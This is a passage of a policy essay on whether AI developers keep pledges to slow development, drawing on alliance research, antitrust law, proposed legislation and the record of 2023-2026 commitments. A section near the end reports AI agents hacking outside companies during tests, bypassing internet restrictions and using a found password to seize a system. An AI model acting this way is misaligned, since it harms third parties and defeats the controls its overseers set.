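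The last of these results is relevant to OpenAI's Charter, because a promise to stop competing removes one obstacle for the leader, much as a neutrality pact does. A cautious leader can use that freedom to slow down, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but a reckless one can use it to go faster. OpenAI therefore had good reason to limit its offer to safety-conscious projects.

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, compared the amount of conflict before and after states formed alliances. Each observation covers ten years and records whether a state formed an alliance in the fifth. They concluded that defensive alliances tend to provoke conflict. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because states often seek allies because they expect conflict, which may occur with or without an alliance.

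Leeds and Johnson replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that the deterrent effect survives many of the changes Kenwick and colleagues made to the research design. The political scientist James Morrow then re-analysed both sides' data and argued in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* that each side had included cases that couldn't settle the question. Once he removed those cases, alliances seemed to provoke only when the two states had no recent history of conflict or alliances, and to deter when they had such a history. Morrow calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right because the result depends on which cases a model excludes.

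If Morrow is right, a pact among American developers or Western governments might provoke China less than many people fear, because the two sides already treat each other as rivals. But a defence pact threatens only a state that attacks, whereas AI developers that pool their research also get closer to a more powerful model, so China could see the pact itself as the start of a race.

Preparing in peacetime seems to help allies deter attacks. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes Leeds and her co-authors' study of alliances from 1816 to 2000. States whose alliances required a high level of military coordination were 23% less likely to be the target of a military dispute than states whose alliances required little. Some of that difference may be because close friends are more willing to plan together.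 But planning also makes help faster and easier to give, and an attacker can see it happening. AI developers could agree in advance how to share incident data, or rehearse what each would do in the first 48 hours after evaluators reported a secret training run.

### Promises not to attack

Non-aggression pacts should be the most relevant precedent for a pledge not to escalate, and states have kept them less often than most other types of alliance commitment. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states kept 37% of non-aggression commitments when a war tested them, compared with 41% for defence, 74% for offence and 78% for neutrality.

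Studies of the pacts' peacetime effects have more favourable but mixed results. Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme examined 75 pacts between states able to fight each other and found that signing made conflict less likely, though the effect faded with time. In *Allying for Peace*, Long, Nordstrom and Baek argue that promises of non-aggression, procedures for settling disputes and permanent joint organisations help to keep peace between allies. Other researchers have found no effect, or more conflict.

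Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a pact. Yonatan Lupu and Paul Poast studied 137 agreements, but only 29 had "non-aggression" in their names, and many of the rest were friendship treaties between states with little reason to fight. Lupu and Poast also think that rivals tend to sign such pacts after their rivalry has ended, to let others know it is over. If so, the pacts do little to cause the peace that follows.

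States signed 22 of those 29 named pacts between 1919 and 1941. The Soviet Union signed twelve and Nazi Germany six, including their pact with each other in August 1939, which Germany broke 22 months later. Governments planning to expand had good reason to sign, because a pact could keep their enemies from joining forces until it was too late. A developer that plans to race has a similar motive to promise restraint. It would presumably resist inspections and penalties, so asking developers to accept them is one way to find out which ones to trust.

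### Why write a promise down

In *Alliances: Why Write Them Down?* (2000), Morrow argues that written treaties can affect what states do even though no court can enforce them. States whose interests coincide will help each other without a treaty, and a treaty may not bind states whose interests conflict, but most cases lie in between. Suppose a state would lose 10 by fighting for an ally and 7 by letting it fall. It will stay out unless breaking a written promise would add a loss of more than 3, in reputation or at home. Negotiating the text also forces the parties to discover which situations they disagree about, and enemies can learn from the text which attacks will bring a response.

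Written treaties also have disadvantages. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), Charles Lipson wrote that states may avoid them because informal agreements are quicker to make, easier to change, and less public, and don't need a legislature's approval. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy privately told the Soviet Union that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and it did so within months. A treaty would have taken too long and caused an uproar among his allies.

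A pledge can take effect faster than a treaty, which matters for AI because a developer might build a decisive lead in the time that ratification alone would take. NATO's founders were eager to cooperate, but their treaty still took more than four months to come into force after they signed it in April 1949, on top of the time spent negotiating it. Anthropic could begin its delay as soon as its leaders decided to.

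Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that states can choose terms between a binding treaty and an informal agreement by varying how binding the terms are, how precise they are and whether a third party interprets them. Softer terms suit parties that want to protect their freedom, or that don't yet know how the agreement will work out. Both reasons apply to AI, since nobody knows where the dangerous threshold is or how well perplexity will measure progress towards it.

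On this view, developers could start with a pledge that isn't legally binding but has exact triggers and an outside judge. Evaluators would still expose a breach, and the parties could correct a badly chosen threshold within weeks. A binding promise to develop AI "responsibly" would restrain developers less, because a court would have little to enforce. The parties could make the precise pledge binding once they had seen it work.

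### Which treaties achieve their aims

Alliances are only a small share of the treaties states sign. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties of all kinds and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Including a way to enforce the treaty was the only design choice that showed potential to make treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea and security more effective.

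Trade treaties probably succeed partly because a breach harms someone who can respond. If one country raises its tariffs illegally, another loses exports and can raise its own. When a government breaks a human rights treaty, the victims are usually its own citizens, and other governments lose little by ignoring the breach. An AI pledge resembles a trade treaty in this respect, because rivals lose ground when one party races ahead. But retaliation in kind is much less attractive with AI, because a race to build dangerous systems may be irreversible, unlike a trade war.

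The review by Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties seemed to work mainly through what officials learned from one another and came to regard as normal, more than through slow legal processes. This gives some support to pledges to inform. Engineers who regularly discuss accidents with their counterparts at other companies may come to treat certain practices as unacceptable, even without a rule against them. But such habits take time to form, and companies replace their staff and strategies quickly.

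### From states at war to companies in a race

None of the reliability figures for alliances can serve as the probability that a developer will keep its pledge. The most basic reason is that a developer's pledge is tested far more often. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, wars tested defence pacts only 59 times in the 129 years to 1944, whereas a developer that has pledged not to train a model could break its pledge on any day. If it has a 97% chance of keeping the pledge in any one month, its chance of keeping it for two years is only about 48%. That is similar to the rate for wartime alliances, even though the developer is far more reliable each time its pledge is tested.

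Secrecy further weakens the comparison, because a party to an AI agreement can break it without anyone noticing. When one state invades another, the victim's allies know that their promise applies, and everyone can see whether they fight. The alliance studies therefore measure willingness to respond to an obvious attack, and they offer no guidance on undetected breaches.

Companies have some advantages over states in keeping commitments. A state can lose thousands of lives by honouring a defence pact, while a company that honours a delay loses money and market position. Developers in the same country also answer to a government that can make their promises binding and punish whoever breaks them, whereas allied states have no such authority above them. But keeping a promise rarely destroys a state, while a company that falls a year behind could lose its investors and never recover. A company's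 owners can also replace the executives who made the promise, or sell the business to someone who never agreed to it.

Agreements between the United States and China are closer to the cases in the data, but still differ from them substantially. Weak states account for a large share of the alliances that wars have tested, and Berkemeier and Fuhrmann suggest that nuclear weapons may have kept the strongest states out of the sample.

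The findings about why promises fail probably apply to AI pledges better than the percentages do. In either setting, exact terms should reduce disputes about what a party must do, and advance planning should speed up a response. Leeds's result about changes in power matters most, because power shifts much faster in AI. NATO's members agreed that none could leave for 20 years, and that each must then give a year's notice. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a party that gave a year's notice could have four times as much by the time the agreement stopped binding it. An AI agreement with a notice period would therefore need to stop a departing party from adding chips during that period.

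## What companies may lawfully agree and what legislation adds

Restraint reduces the danger most when every developer adopts it together, but joint restraint is also the most likely to break competition law. A company may slow down on its own for any reason. If it agrees with a rival to slow down, US and EU authorities may treat the two as a cartel, even if both only wanted to prevent a disaster.

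### When a pause counts as a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering the companies' reasons, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause takes this form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

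Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition in engineering was too dangerous, since Congress had already chosen competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies.

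The US government can prosecute cartels as crimes, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses. If a pause made 50 million subscriptions, at $20 a month each, worth 5% less for six months, customers would lose $300 million and the damages would be $900 million. That is small compared with the $25 billion value of a six-week head start in the earlier deposit calculation. A company's lawyers would probably worry more about prosecution and years of litigation.

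The EU's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its list of prohibited agreements includes those that limit or control "technical development", wording that fits an AI slowdown better than anything in the Sherman Act. An agreement is exempt if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it must and leaves substantial competition in place.

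Two EU cases suggest how competition law might treat an AI pause. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls that carmakers had to pay about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than emission rules required. Their agreement covered only how quickly they would clean up their exhausts, not prices. About two decades earlier, the European Commission had let washing-machine makers agree to drop their least efficient models, because buyers would save electricity and the environment would benefit. The purpose of an AI pause is closer to that of the washing-machine agreement. But the washing-machine makers kept competing to build better machines, and a pause would stop that kind of competition.

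### From sharing warnings to shutting out a rival

The risk depends heavily on what developers agree to do. The ratings below are a rough guide, since courts judge each arrangement on its facts:

| What developers agree to do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share incident reports or new ways of attacking models | Low | Each can protect its own models without learning its rivals' plans |
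| Use the same safety tests | Low to moderate | Each still decides what to do about the results, but a costly test could exclude small rivals |
| Exchange training plans or unreleased capabilities | Moderate to high | Rivals could use the information to stop competing on speed |
| Set a release date or a limit on training | High | The agreement restricts output directly |
| Jointly deny chips or cloud computing to a company that breaks ranks | High | This is a group boycott |

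Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar line. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq considers that statement a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but doubts that it covers the pace of development. Exchanging information can also carry legal risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department has argued that sharing information can break the law even without an agreement to fix prices, and even if companies share only aggregated data.

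Developers could reduce this risk by showing their training records to an independent evaluator, who would tell the others only whether each company had kept its promise. This would also keep rivals from learning how close the race is.

Punishing a company that breaks an agreement is harder to do lawfully. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and set up their own tribunal to hear disputes. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941, holding that even illegal copying would not have justified the boycott. A cloud provider can normally close a developer's account on its own, but three providers that agree to do so may be running a boycott. Companies therefore can't safely plan together to cut off a developer's cloud computing, even though this is one of the fastest responses to a breach.

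### Four versions of a joint pause

Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that fails. The developer would also stop work on similar models, restrict access to those it had already released, and publish no related research. Its competitors would learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Work would resume once the models met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test that triggered the pause.

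They describe four ways to organise this. The last column follows Felstead's analysis:

| Version | What binds a developer | Who checks | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its competitors | The competitors | High |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with a shared auditor | The auditor | Moderate |
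| Legal requirement | A statute | A regulator | Very low |

A pausing agreement is stronger than public pressure, but a developer could still pay the contractual penalty and continue. Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor, which they think comes close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. They also guess that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, but note that they are not antitrust experts.

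Felstead is less optimistic, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. An American case supports that doubt. In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us made separate deals with toy makers, who each agreed to withhold products from discount warehouse clubs as long as their rivals did too. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. A developer that signs with an auditor only because its competitors are signing would be in a similar position.

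This creates a problem for conditional and matching pledges, which work because each party holds back on the understanding that the others will. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Companies can avoid creating that evidence by keeping their promises vague and separate, but vague promises give rivals little reason to slow down.

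### What competition authorities said in 2026

American companies have had little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them. They took comments until May but had issued no new guidelines when aicentral wrote.

Amodei's September essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reports that he called this his personal opinion and feared that such companies wanted to keep out challengers.

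The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* quotes him as saying that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

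According to *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (Perlman, 2026), the EU's antitrust chief raised concerns in September about the need to regulate AI companies. The headline suggests that she did not see competition itself as the danger. None of these officials approved or condemned a specific plan to slow down.

OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That doesn't contradict Amodei, because the talks seem to have concerned safety cooperation rather than a joint limit on development. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* also describes a proposal by US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. The proposal would protect many pledges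 to share information but not a pledge to limit development.

Customers can sue regardless of what the agencies decide. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that Amodei's essay and the other executives' same-day replies amounted to an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The case looks weak on those facts, because US courts require more than similar behaviour to prove a conspiracy, and the executives' messages set no pace or date. A joint text that specified numbers would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

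### What existing laws require

A statute largely removes the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The four largest American developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a speed limit that they couldn't agree to among themselves without antitrust risk.

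The laws they already face deal mainly with transparency and safety practices:

- **European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, and can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover.
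- **California.** Since January 2026, a law known as SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident.
- **Illinois.** State laws on AI in therapy and hiring restrict particular uses of a model, whatever the speed at which its developer trained it.

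None of these laws limits how fast a developer can train its next model, as long as it meets its safety and reporting duties. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, argues that Europe had put much of what Amodei wanted into law by August 2025. That is a fair point about outside scrutiny of models, but less so about the pace of development.

The EU rules may soon face a test. The Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ reported on 4 December 2026, in *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were likely to face EU investigations over incidents that came to light in the summer.

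California's SB 53 could give a voluntary pledge some legal force. If a developer wrote a pause into its published plan and then ignored it, the state could seek up to $1 million per violation. The pledge would be unilateral, so it would raise little antitrust risk. But the penalty is trivial compared with the value of a head start, and the developer can rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. It can also leave its most demanding promises out of the plan. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document.

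### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay calls for a federal law that goes much further than the state laws. It would have five main parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block an unsafe one.
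3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A limit on recursive self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model could not help improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing.** The government could stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching progress on safety.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that these rules would be a minimum, so states could pass stricter ones, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied. Amodei argues for legislation on the grounds that one company that breaks its voluntary commitments can endanger everyone. An Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan quotes him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A law can bind a company that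 would never make a voluntary promise, but only if a regulator can detect and punish violations.

The fourth principle would affect recursive self-improvement most directly. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Suppose a developer needs six months to build each model and wants to use its newest model from the start of that work. Without a wait, it can build two generations a year. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to nine months, or four generations in three years. If AI models cut the building time to one month, the developer could build 12 generations a year without the wait but only three with it. The rule would therefore slow development more as AI models made building faster, which is when it would be most needed.

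The wait would slow development less than this, because the developer could keep using its previous model for research in the meantime. It could also split a large advance into small ones. If the rule applied only to a model at least 10% more capable than the last one, ten improvements of 9% would multiply capability by almost 2.4 without triggering a wait. To prevent this, regulators would have to measure each model against the last one that completed the wait. They would also need to know how developers used their models internally, which embedded evaluators could help them check.

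An agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. This would help if tests went badly, but the law's effect would then depend on who ran the agency and how much companies could pressure them.

### Too strict for some and too weak for others

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulation would serve the companies it is supposed to control. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while firms that make many small custom models cannot. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had made a similar complaint in September about Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver.

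A size threshold would answer much of Sacks's objection. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier proposal, would regulate only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Most of the small models he describes would be exempt. But a compliance programme costing $50 million a year would take 10% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and only 0.1% at one earning $50 billion, so his objection is stronger for a growing challenger than for a small start-up. Some safety advocates also worry about the small models that a threshold would exempt, because users can download them and remove their safeguards.

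Others think the proposal is far too weak. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks that Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that nothing in his plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

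Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, now with official approval. thezvi has a related concern about the first two principles. Companies already write risk reports and test their models, and it isn't clear how a law would stop an unwilling company from manipulating the reports or the tests.

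The lack of reliable tests seriously weakens the second and fifth principles, since a regulator has to judge a model before blocking it. A fixed wait or a general pause requires no finding that a model is dangerous, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would still need a test for what counts as superintelligent. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. That objection is much weaker against a pause that those states have joined and others can verify.

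### Developers beyond the law's reach

A US law could cover every company that trains or sells models in the United States, but not a Chinese developer that trains and sells only in China. The EU's AI Act reaches foreign companies by regulating access to the EU market, so a developer can avoid it by staying out of that market. Regulating market access works reasonably well for commercial releases but does little about a secret government project or a model that its developer uses only for research.

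If a 90-day wait set American companies back a full three months per generation and Chinese developers kept their current pace, the American lead of six to seven months would be almost gone after two generations. Both assumptions are pessimistic, because American research would continue during the wait and Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy. Amodei wants to protect the lead by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. He also wants better protection for model weights and stricter measures against distillation. These steps might allow more time for a domestic speed limit, but they would not make China adopt one.

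Congress would also have to pass the law. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more willing to act, but Trump could veto any bill it passes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so supporters of a speed limit would need many Republican votes.

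## Whether companies have kept their commitments

No law yet limits how fast a developer may train its next model, so any restraint so far has come from the companies themselves. But a kept promise does not always show restraint. Suppose a lab plans to start a training run in January because its new chips arrive then. If it promises in November to wait until January, keeping that promise does not delay the run.

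A company complies with a commitment when it does what it promised. The commitment restrains the company only if it leads the company to accept a disadvantage it would otherwise have avoided. Even a broken promise can restrain a company. A lab that promises to wait twelve weeks and starts after eight has broken its word, but the promise still delayed it by eight weeks if it would otherwise have started at once.

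Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise when the promise is exact. To judge whether the promise restrained the company, they have to estimate what the company would have done without it. The order of events can help with that estimate. A promise can't have caused a delay that the company chose before making the promise, and a pause that starts soon after an accident was probably caused more by the accident than by an earlier pledge.

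### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, sharing information about risks and publishing reports on what new models could do, but none required a company to slow its AI development.

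*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score all 16 companies on their public disclosures. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

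Because the scores measure disclosure, a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, so the 17% probably understates what companies were doing. But their security also had real flaws. In 2026 Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and Mathur reports that Amodei considered the number representative of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry.

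High scores don't prove that the commitments restrained companies, either. OpenAI published a long safety report on GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to publish such reports. It could therefore earn points on that commitment by continuing what it already did.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies, some from outside the United States, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. This was a real commitment to restraint, although each company could choose its own thresholds.

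The deadline seems to have prompted many signatories to publish. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all released their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. But publishing a document takes a large company little effort, and some signatories still missed the date. The French company Mistral AI had no framework by then. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months and took about six.

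The best-known dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short report on its capabilities and safety tests, until 16 April. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google, which had labelled the first release experimental, replied that it had honoured its commitments.

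Google can fairly argue that it kept to the wording of the Seoul text, which calls for public transparency about how companies carry out their commitments but sets no deadline for individual models and lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information. It has a weaker case that it served the text's purpose, because people were using the model for 22 days before they could read about its risks, whatever Google called the release. Publishing the card on time would have required little of Google. If a company puts a launch date ahead of an easy promise, its rivals have reason to doubt that it would keep a harder one.

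A company can also stay compliant by changing its commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, and in 2023 the company promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections before fully defining the fourth level. The policy at the time had capability thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed early-warning tests that Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

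The same release also provides some of the better evidence for such policies. Anthropic's tests suggested that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, and the company applied the stricter protections that its policy had specified in advance. Anthropic might have added some safeguards anyway, but the policy gave its staff a standard to cite when the launch was close.

### Pauses after the summer's attacks

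By June 2026 the companies were directly discussing the pace of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, should set the rules. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. However, any training that stopped that summer did so because of how the companies' own models behaved.

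Between July and September, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates:

- **OpenAI, 21 July.** Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **Anthropic, 30 July.** After reviewing 141,000 test runs, the company found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
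- **Meta, 5 August.** Its Muse model had reached the internet during a badly configured test and hacked another company.
- **Google, 18 September.** Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. On 7 August it said that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is one of the few times in the year when an earlier promise may have influenced what a company did, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the critical level.

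Later in August OpenAI announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pauses probably delayed the launch by weeks at most.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more advanced model, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. In November OpenAI wrote that its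 September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

Anthropic, too, stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks because of the incidents it had disclosed in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It later disclosed more test failures in its filing for a stock market listing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Four models had reached real computer systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One of them was working on an impossible task when it found a stored password and used it to take control of someone else's system. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

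These pauses were costly and showed real restraint, but the incidents explain most of them. The companies also had ordinary business reasons to stop, because an agent that attacks strangers exposes its maker to lawsuits and few customers would want to run one on their own systems. The summer's record shows that a developer will stop when its own model misbehaves in a way everyone can see. It is much weaker evidence that a developer will stop because of a danger that is only forecast, which is the case most pledges to refrain have to cover.

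OpenAI's second pause began just as its closest competitor, Anthropic, was shipping a stronger product. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources in reporting on 19 September that Anthropic was weighing a new release to counter the success of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three days later.

### What followed the September essay

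Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. The release did not break a promise, though critics saw it as hypocritical. Amodei had called for companies and governments to agree on a pace together, and Anthropic had committed itself only to admitting embedded evaluators.

ABC News reported that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. His promise is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer matching another's. Anthropic kept its promise within about a month, when it let six METR employees into its offices and systems. thezvi credits both companies for letting evaluators in, but thinks neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, largely because both have intellectual property to protect.

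By the test above, the evaluator pledge counts as a small restraint. Anthropic had worked with METR before, but it probably wouldn't have opened its internal systems to outsiders this widely without the public promise. Keeping the pledge takes some staff time and risks leaking secrets. It doesn't slow training, except perhaps indirectly, if a developer holds back from something because it expects evaluators to object.

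Altman also said in September that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. According to Berkowitz, he explained that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If that was the reason, OpenAI gave up a great deal of money for safety. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to see how investors received Anthropic's shares, a sensible commercial reason for the same decision. Both reasons may be true, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

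Politics probably influenced the September statements as well. Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid strict rules written by others. A company that slows down to avoid legislation has little reason to stay slow once that threat fades.

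### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms, which create four layers of oversight in each company:

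1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They must also keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

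The requirement about hacking responds to the summer's incidents. The signatories also agreed to meet and develop common standards, and accepted that turning the four steps into law might make sense later.

A company could satisfy all four layers without slowing down, and the accord sets no penalties, as Gan points out. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies could pass six different audits. One auditor might spend months inside a company while another reviews documents for a week.

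For more than two months the accord had no dates. The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA (2026) reports what they agreed:

| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls |
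| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

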